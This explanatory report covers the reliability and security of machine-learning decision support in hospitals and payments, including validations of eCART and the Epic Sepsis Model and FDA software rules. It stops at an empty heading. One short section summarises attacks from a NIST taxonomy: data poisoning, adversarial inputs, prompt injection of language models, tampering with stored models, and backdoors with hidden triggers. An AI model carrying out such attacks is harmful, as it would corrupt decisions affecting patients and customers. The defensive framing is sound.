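# Machine learning in high-stakes clinical and financial decisions: reliability and security requirements

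## What decision-support models do and what reliable and secure mean

Decision support is software whose output informs a person's or an institution's decision. Simple versions have long existed. A nurse can add up points for pulse, breathing and blood pressure on paper and call a doctor when the total is high. In machine-learning versions, a program uses many past cases with known outcomes to build a model that turns the facts of a new case into a number. Hospitals use such numbers to identify patients who are getting worse, payment companies to stop fraud, lenders to assess applicants, and investment firms to trade.

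A wrong number can cause a death or a large financial loss. A model is reliable if its errors stay within what its users can accept, in the setting and for the purpose they use it for. It is secure if nobody can manipulate its output for their own purposes. Robustness is part of both, and means that performance stays acceptable when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or deliberately.

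### From score to action

eCART is a warning system for hospital wards. Churpek, Carey and colleagues describe its fifth version in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025). It uses 97 inputs from a patient's electronic record, including vital signs, laboratory results and recent trends, to estimate the chance that the patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It converts the estimate to a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it whenever a new observation enters the record. A score of 93 or more marks moderate risk, and 97 or more marks high risk. At Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in Connecticut, a nurse responds to an elevated score by rechecking the patient's vital signs and, if needed, calling a rapid response team, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Yale New Haven Health uses eCART to support clinicians and patients*.

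Card payments leave less room for human judgment. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a guide for merchants who use its fraud tools, describes default settings under which every payment gets a score from 0 to 99 and is blocked at 75 or above. Payments that score from 65 to 74 go through, though merchants on some plans can hold them for manual review. For a blocked payment, the human decision came earlier, when somebody set the threshold. Often the software company's customer sets it. In a worked example from SoFi Tech Solutions' *Card Transaction Risk GScore*, a bank has chosen a cut-off of 0.7, knowing that some honest cardholders will have their cards refused. A card payment that scores 0.75 therefore counts as high risk.

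Other models output a price instead of a risk. The firm then makes an offer, for example to buy a house, and the margin it demands has the same function as the threshold.

### Five measures of performance

The cancer model ADNEX illustrates the standard measures. It estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports its results for 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10% probability, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer.

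Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 414 of 578, or 72%. A doctor looking at an alert needs the PPV, because sensitivity and specificity describe patients who are already known to be ill or not.

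All three change when the threshold moves, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91, which means that in about nine in ten pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, it gave the woman with cancer the higher score.

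A model can rank patients well and still get their risks wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to be ill. ADNEX was poorly calibrated. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but the women had 434, or 23% more. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not detect this error. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but put even a woman at extreme risk below the threshold for extensive surgery.

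The threshold itself carries a judgement about costs. Setting it at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a woman with cancer needed. Clinicians from several countries, asked for a reasonable range, went from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each needed one) to 40% (three for every two). A measure called net benefit builds this in. It takes true positives per patient and subtracts false positives per patient, weighted by the odds of the threshold, in this case 1 to 9:

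414/894 − (1/9 × 164/894) = 0.44

Performing extensive surgery on all 894 women without a model would score 0.43, so at this threshold the model was barely better, despite its high AUROC. It would be more useful to a surgeon who sets a higher threshold.

### Why rare events produce false alarms

Almost half of the women in that study had cancer. Most decision-support models are used to detect something much rarer, so most of their alarms are false even when the model is good. Two invented cases show the arithmetic.

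| | Patients | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Number screened | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| True cases (ill or fraudulent) | 50 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| True alerts | 40 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 20 |
| False alerts | 95 | 999 |
| PPV | 30% | 7% |

The payment model has the same sensitivity and a tenth of the false-positive rate, yet its alerts are far less trustworthy, because 1% of 99,900 honest payments is still 999 payments. For half of its alerts to be right it could afford only 80 false ones, which would take a specificity of 99.92%. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of true cases among everyone screened:

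PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Real fraud can be rarer than the table assumes. *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that electronic money had the highest fraud rate of any payment type in Cyprus in the first half of 2025, at 0.016% of transactions. At that rate, the same model would have a PPV of just over 1%. Payment firms accept such a low PPV because the sums are large. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024 at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or €4.2 billion.

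Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is a poor measure here. The patient model in the table is right 89.5% of the time, while a model that never flagged anybody would be right 95% of the time but miss every ill patient.

Deployed systems fit this pattern. When Churpek and colleagues tested eCART on past admissions, a threshold of 93 caught 51.8% of the scores that preceded a deterioration, with a PPV of 9.0%. A score of 93 out of 100 therefore does not mean a 93% risk. Raising the threshold to 97 increased the PPV to 14.2% but cut the sensitivity to 38.6%. (These figures count individual scores, and one patient may have dozens.) In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which produced about six false alerts for each true one despite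 an AUROC of 0.86. In guidance for card issuers that it has since retired, Stripe estimated that the setting that caught the most fraud caught 25–30% of it, and that 10–15% of the charges flagged at that setting were fraudulent. The setting that declined the fewest charges caught roughly 10–15% of fraud, and roughly 25–30% of the charges it flagged were fraudulent.

Whether such a PPV is tolerable depends on the consequences of an alert. A nurse can recheck a pulse in a few minutes, but a shop may lose a sale when a card is refused.

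### What people do with the output

Staff who see mostly false alarms may stop responding to alarms. The hospital group in *Multicenter impact of a real time early warning system on mortality* had tried two earlier warning scores, but staff complained of alarm fatigue and the scores showed no clear benefit. The group then introduced eCART at seven hospitals, along with fixed steps for nurses and regular feedback to each unit. Among patients whose score stayed at 93 or above for at least an hour, mortality fell from 12.1% in the year before the change to 10.3% in the year after.

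That result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody assigned patients or hospitals at random. The share of stays that reached the threshold also rose from 15.6% to 17.5%, so the second group may have included less ill patients. Across all stays, the published figures work out to a death rate of about 2.04% before and 1.98% after.

People can also trust a model too much and accept its suggestions without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates two forms of it: following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured the first form. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came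 from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the size of the effect in a working clinic is uncertain. Still, a plan that relies on an expert to catch the model's mistakes has to account for automation bias.

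### How a model becomes unreliable

Some models perform poorly from the start. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared scores on 362,926 patient encounters. eCART did best, but two other AI scores did worse than NEWS, a points system that a nurse can work out without a computer. External validation, which means testing a model on data from places or times not used to build it, can reveal such weaknesses. The eCART team built its model at seven hospitals in Illinois and tested it at 21 in four other states. The AUROC was 0.834 on past admissions and 0.828 on new ones, though on the past data it ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 between hospital groups. The test also showed a calibration error, as the model underestimated risk for the patients with the highest scores. The team included staff of AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, but a test of this size is still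 good evidence that the model works at other hospitals.

A sound model can perform worse over time because of drift, a change after deployment in the model's inputs or in how they relate to the outcome. Payment fraud is a likely example. EBA reported a rise in schemes that manipulate account holders into making the payment themselves, and a model trained mainly on stolen-card fraud will have had few examples of them. AUROC may not reveal the problem, and *From principles to practice* notes that a model with an acceptable AUROC can still be unsafe if its calibration deteriorates after deployment.

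Drift is hard to monitor because acting on a score can remove the evidence of whether it was right. Once a payment company has blocked a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate, and a patient whom doctors treat in time looks afterwards like a false alarm. Stripe deals with this by altering the reported score on a small subset of payments so that it can measure how its models perform.

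An institution that finds drift can rebuild the model or refit its probabilities. A quicker remedy is an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. For example, a lender might add two percentage points to every predicted default rate when a recession begins. The overlay corrects the output but leaves the faulty model in place, so somebody has to decide when to remove it.

The remaining possibility is that the model works but people use it for something it was not built for. Yale New Haven plans to extend eCART to patients aged 2 to 18, although the clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, covers only adults. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the group's own data showed "statistically significant performance" in children. That means the model did better than chance, but a nurse could not learn from it how many alerts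 will be false or whether 93 is the right threshold for a four-year-old.

### What an attacker can change

Reliability tests measure how a model performs on the cases it ordinarily receives. An attacker chooses the case and will look for one where the model fails, so a good validation result doesn't prove that the model is secure. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. Three targets of attack matter most for decision support.

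- **The training data.** Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it behaves wrongly. The attacker inserts or modifies training records, sometimes to degrade the whole model and sometimes to change its answer for a few chosen cases. The damage is done before the model goes into use.
- **The inputs.** An attacker who cannot touch the model can alter what goes into it, for instance by changing an image so slightly that a person notices nothing and the model's answer flips. With a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that answers in free text, words are enough: prompt injection is text placed in the input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions.
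- **The stored model.** A trained model is a file of numerical parameters plus the code that runs it. Whoever can write to that file can change the output directly. A supplier can do so before delivery, and an employee with the right password can do so at any time.

Some attacks have more than one target. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to a hidden pattern and later puts that pattern into an input. Until then, the model may pass every ordinary test. Vassilev and colleagues add that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist for some cryptography, and that most defences are used because they seem to work. Security therefore depends heavily on controlling who may change data, code and parameters.

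### Who has to find the failure

US regulators oversee medicine by regulating products and banking by supervising institutions. The FDA enforces a law on the safety and effectiveness of drugs and devices, which covers some medical software, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022). Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), which is not itself enforceable, each bank is responsible for managing the risks of its models, including those it buys.

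A product review examines software before it is sold. If the model later drifts at one hospital, or staff there ignore its alerts, the hospital has to look for the signs in its own records. Bank supervisors already expect banks to monitor their models for such problems. Hospitals have ethical and legal obligations to manage risks to patients, as the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) stresses, but *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that few do much to evaluate models on their own data.

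## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals: the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Antibiotics and fluids work best early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses in its first hours, so hospitals want software that can spot it.

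Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and had 41.3% of the US inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The records already contain the measurements and orders that a warning model needs. Epic offers its customers a sepsis model that runs inside the software, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on.

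### The first version and the Michigan test

Epic released version 1 of the model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data. The data came from three healthcare organisations that Epic did not name, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert, and Epic suggested a score from 5 to 8. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

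In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre from December 2018 to October 2019 with a definition of sepsis close to the one federal agencies use. The AUROC was 0.63. The counts below are for an alert threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
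|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552) while raising an alert on 18% of all patients. The PPV was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at the first alert for each. The bottom rows show that an alert added little information. A patient picked at random had a 6.6% chance of sepsis, compared with 12.1% for a patient with an alert and 5.4% for a patient without one.

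Doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged. These are the patients an alert could have helped most.

Results at other hospitals were similar to Michigan's. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites and 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval entirely below Epic's range. Nine of the sites came from a single research project, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model performed worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients, and best at the two where it was rarest, at under 5%.

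### What the model had learned to predict

Epic's figures and Michigan's differ partly because of the outcome label, the rule that decides which past cases count as sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, named two faults in Epic's label. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, but billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. It also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on that label learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. A warning would be most useful in cases that doctors recognise late or never, but the label misdates those cases or leaves them out.

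The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and raises the score. The model then appears to predict sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria, although the doctor already suspected it. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage.

They measured its effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they took the highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved that time earlier.

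| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When the researchers excluded every score that followed such an order, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance, and a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital.

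Some decline was inevitable because an earlier cut-off leaves the model less data, but the size of the decline varied by order. Cutting off the data at the blood culture order alone reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while cutting it off at the fluids order left it at 0.61. Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect an infection in the blood, so much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from the suspicions of the doctors it was meant to warn.

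### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before they go live. It argued that the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, while doctors and ward nurses would need a higher one with fewer false alarms. Epic also said that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

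Epic reasonably argues that the threshold should suit the person who gets the alert, and the 183 patients count in the model's favor. The rest of the reply is weaker. A threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it for alerts. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms but could only have added to the 67% of cases missed. Changing the threshold also cannot improve the AUROC.

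Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic later changed its definition. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) that a new model used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition published in 2016. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if a suspected infection coincides with a measurable worsening of organ function. The spokesperson also said that work on the model had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out.

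### The second version

Version 2 reached customers in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Such a model can weigh a fast pulse differently in a feverish 80-year-old than in a healthy 25-year-old, which a simple weighted sum cannot do. A hospital can also retrain the model on data from its own past patients. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did this with about 250,000 patient encounters.

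The largest test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026). It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
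|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUROCs are not directly comparable with the 0.63 reported in 2021, because the new study also included people who came to the emergency department and went home. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. The study design may have favored version 2, because staff saw its alerts but not those from version 1. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can make the patient more likely to be counted.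 Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was small.

Leakage from clinicians' actions still inflates the model's measured performance, though far less than it did for its predecessor. When Wong and colleagues discarded every score that came after a clinician's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues did a similar check at Mass General Brigham, where the model was running silently. Discarding the scores that followed a culture or an antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but discarding those that followed a lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

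Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 septic patients), 0.94 under the definition that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, uses to grade hospitals (2,366 patients), and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition (3,881 patients). A hospital can therefore learn little from a vendor's performance figure without knowing which definition the vendor used.

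The 60% sensitivity in the table also needs correcting. In the first hour after a patient arrives, version 2 gives no dependable score until a blood count is back, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital could detect some of these cases by drawing blood sooner, without changing the model.

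### Why a threshold does not transfer

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer, because it needs a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60%. Nobody would have noticed the missed cases from the alerts themselves, which would only have become rarer. If Emory had copied Michigan's 14, it would have caught more sepsis but raised many more false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommends starting an evaluation at 25. That setting would give less than 60% sensitivity at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three.

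The Epic Sepsis Model's score is not a probability and has no fixed meaning outside the hospital that produced it. Tuning gives each site a somewhat different model, with scores on a different scale. Patients also differ between hospitals. The Michigan and Oregon data came from large referral centres, where patients are sicker, stay longer and more often develop sepsis after admission. Sepsis that develops after admission is harder to predict than sepsis already present when a patient arrives at the emergency department.

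The reliability of an alert can vary between hospitals even when thresholds are adjusted to give equal sensitivity. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity of the four, but a lower PPV than Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. Reliability also varies between groups of patients within one hospital system. In Tuttle and colleagues' Tufts data, the model at a threshold of 25 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of non-septic patients under 34 but 32% of those over 69.

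A hospital that wants to use the model therefore has to run it silently on its own patients first, count the alerts and missed cases at each possible threshold, and choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than its staff can handle. It can't assume that the FDA has done this testing. It has to repeat the test after each retraining, since the scale of the scores may have changed.

Many hospitals have not yet moved to the newer model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still running version 1. Three months earlier the figures were 78 and 125 organisations, so customers were switching slowly.

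### One model, three AUROCs

Every AUROC given so far for version 2 treats a hospital visit as a single case. But a nurse sees a new score every 15 minutes and has to decide at each alert whether to act. Tuttle and colleagues measured the model's performance both ways, using 31,951 visits to the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, between August and October 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of these visits. The model ran silently, so its alerts didn't affect treatment. Its AUROC was 0.86 per patient, 0.62 per prediction, and 0.53 per prediction with alerts muted for eight hours after each one.

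The per-patient method represents each visit by its highest score, counting only the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the whole visit for everyone else. This favours the model in two ways.

- **It uses hindsight.** Only somebody who already knows when sepsis began can pick out the eight hours before it. Any false alarm that the same patient set off earlier falls outside the window and drops out of the calculation.
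- **Healthy patients leave early.** The median visit without sepsis lasted 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for visits with sepsis. Someone who goes home after an afternoon in the emergency department has few chances to trigger a false alarm, and so counts as an easy success for the model.

At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 across all patients but 0.75 among those admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and these easy cases raised the overall AUROC.

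Length of visit can also lower a model's measured performance. Kamran and colleagues studied only admitted patients, and those without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, long enough for many of them to receive a high score at some point. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours. The test of version 1 at Michigan was therefore harder than the test of version 2 at Tufts, and the difference between 0.62 and 0.86 overstates how much better the new model is.

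For the per-prediction method, Tuttle and colleagues evaluated each visit hourly, starting two hours after admission. At each hour they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. This method therefore compares patients on their second day in hospital only with others on their second day, and it counts a six-hour false alarm six times. It lowered the AUROC to 0.62 and the PPV from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

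Numbers like that make alert fatigue likely. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of about 60% might be a good balance, but no validation of either version has found a PPV close to that. The usual remedy is to mute further alerts about a patient for a set time after each alert. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour mute would substantially reduce alerts, though it would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

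Muting can also hide the alert that matters, for example if a hypothetical patient's score passes 25 at 08:00 and stays there, and the patient develops sepsis at 16:30.

1. The 08:00 alert comes eight and a half hours before onset. With an eight-hour horizon it counts as false, and a nurse who examines the patient may well find nothing.
2. The software mutes further alerts until 16:00.
3. At each hourly check from 09:00 to 15:00 the score is high and sepsis is less than eight hours away, so all seven warnings would have been correct. Nobody sees them.
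4. When alerts resume at 16:00, half an hour is left.

The per-patient method would count this patient as a success, since the highest score in the last eight hours was above 25, and would not count the false alarm at 08:00. Staff on the ward would have received one alert that seemed wrong, then no more for eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens often, because patients who go on to develop sepsis tend to set off early alarms, which then suppress later ones.

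The figure of 0.53 may understate the model's quality. Tufts used the untuned version, which Epic supplies before a hospital retrains it on its own patients, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would have helped. Tuned versions have scored much higher per prediction, with 0.84 at Mass General Brigham over an eight-hour horizon and 0.75 to 0.85 at Wong and colleagues' four sites over a twelve-hour one. Those teams did not average hour by hour as Tufts did, so tuning may explain only part of the difference. The eight-hour horizon is also a strict choice. An alert at 08:00 might lead a nurse to watch the patient more closely all day, but the calculation does not count that benefit.

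The right horizon depends on what the hospital does with an alert. Wong and colleagues' sites would have had to handle 24 to 69 alerts for each case of sepsis with a four-hour horizon, 21 to 35 with a twelve-hour horizon, and only 4 to 8 if any sepsis later in the stay counted. The last figure is tolerable if an alert puts the patient on a watch list or prompts a quick check by the bedside nurse. The four-hour figure is the relevant one if an alert is supposed to trigger antibiotics immediately.

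### Whether alerts save lives

All these measures describe predictions, but patients benefit only if an alert changes their care. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether version 2 reduces deaths. Most of the evidence on mortality comes from other alert systems, many of which predict deterioration in general.

Randomised trials show that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two. In one, with 598 emergency patients, a flag in the record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The second trial took place at a Thai hospital that was already fast and so had little to gain. The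 share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The sepsis studies in the review that reported fewer deaths were not randomised.

One randomised trial of a broader warning system found fewer deaths, according to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch. The trial covered 74 hospital units in two US health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. Mortality was 0.55% in the units that used the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. That is a surprisingly large effect for an alert, and the trial should be repeated elsewhere before anybody relies on the result. In contrast to Epic's first version, this system used what nurses wrote in the record, which presumably reflects what they had already noticed. An alert may still save lives by passing on what one member of staff already knows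 to a colleague who can act on it.

Three non-randomised studies of hospital alerts report similar reductions in deaths. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied alerts that could bring in a rapid response team and found that 30-day mortality after an alert was 16% lower than in a comparison group. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports 14% fewer deaths among flagged patients in a group of English hospitals. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 164,761 admissions to three South Korean hospitals that introduced a system at different times, and reports a 15% reduction. The agreement is encouraging, but hospitals that introduce an alert usually train staff and reorganise their response at the same time, and these studies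 cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of those changes.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, studied another Epic product, the Epic Deterioration Index. The group set the index to notify rapid response teams automatically whenever a patient entered the highest risk category, so ward nurses didn't have to decide whether to call. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the change, the teams went to 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

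The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for how ill the patients were and by 18% after it, so part of the improvement came from a change in the patients. Even the adjusted figure implies about one death avoided for every three or four extra team visits, which is more than the visits alone are likely to have achieved. The researchers credit the combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notification. They are now testing alerts for patients whose scores are rising quickly. This might also avoid some of the harm from muting, since a patient who gets worse after a first alert would trigger a new one.

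Other designs are harder to interpret. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports on 2,906 alerts in South Korea and finds a 35% lower risk of death when clinicians reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours than when they did not. However, patients were grouped by how clinicians chose to respond. Clinicians may have left some alerts unanswered because the patient was dying and had chosen comfort care, and those deaths would make responding to alerts look more effective than it is.

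Randomised evidence may come from the same country. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) sets out the plan for a trial in which groups of patients switch to the alerts one after another, in random order. Several of the investigators work for VUNO, a South Korean company.

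## US regulation of clinical software: what the FDA reviews and what it leaves to hospitals

The FDA reviews software only if the law counts it as a medical device, so hospitals often use warning models that no regulator has tested. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. A company can sell exempt software without showing the FDA any evidence that it works.

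### The four criteria for exemption

Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
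3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. A doctor's written note that a heart tracing shows atrial fibrillation is also information, while the tracing itself is a signal. The FDA accepts that single measurements and continuous sampling lie on a continuum, and it generally does not treat routine vital signs taken at separate moments as a pattern.

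The fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible, so a tool can meet it even if busy doctors never open the explanation. Because of automation bias, as in the mammogram experiment, the criterion is a weak safeguard unless someone also measures how often clinicians catch the software's errors.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. The agency uses guidance to tell companies how it intends to apply the law, but guidance is not binding.

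The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that gave the user one solution instead of a list of options was a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports that critics in industry and politics objected because developers had to invent choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements for such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool otherwise meets the criteria.

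The FDA has promised not to act, but the tool is not exempt. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has kept its reading of the statute. A later FDA leadership could therefore withdraw the promise without any change in the law. Covington adds that the agency does not define how a developer should judge whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". In practice, the company that sells the tool will judge this first, and doctors may well disagree.

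The FDA also broadened its interpretation of "medical information". In 2022, the term meant the kind of information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Now an input can qualify even if they rarely discuss it, provided that accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care. This change accommodates models that use less familiar facts from the record.

The FDA's 2022 definition of the third criterion excluded software for time-critical decisions. The new definition drops that condition, but one of the agency's examples still treats urgency as relevant. A tool that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the new policy. If the same tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight. The example does not make clear how the FDA would treat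 a prediction for the next week or month.

### Three tools under the criteria

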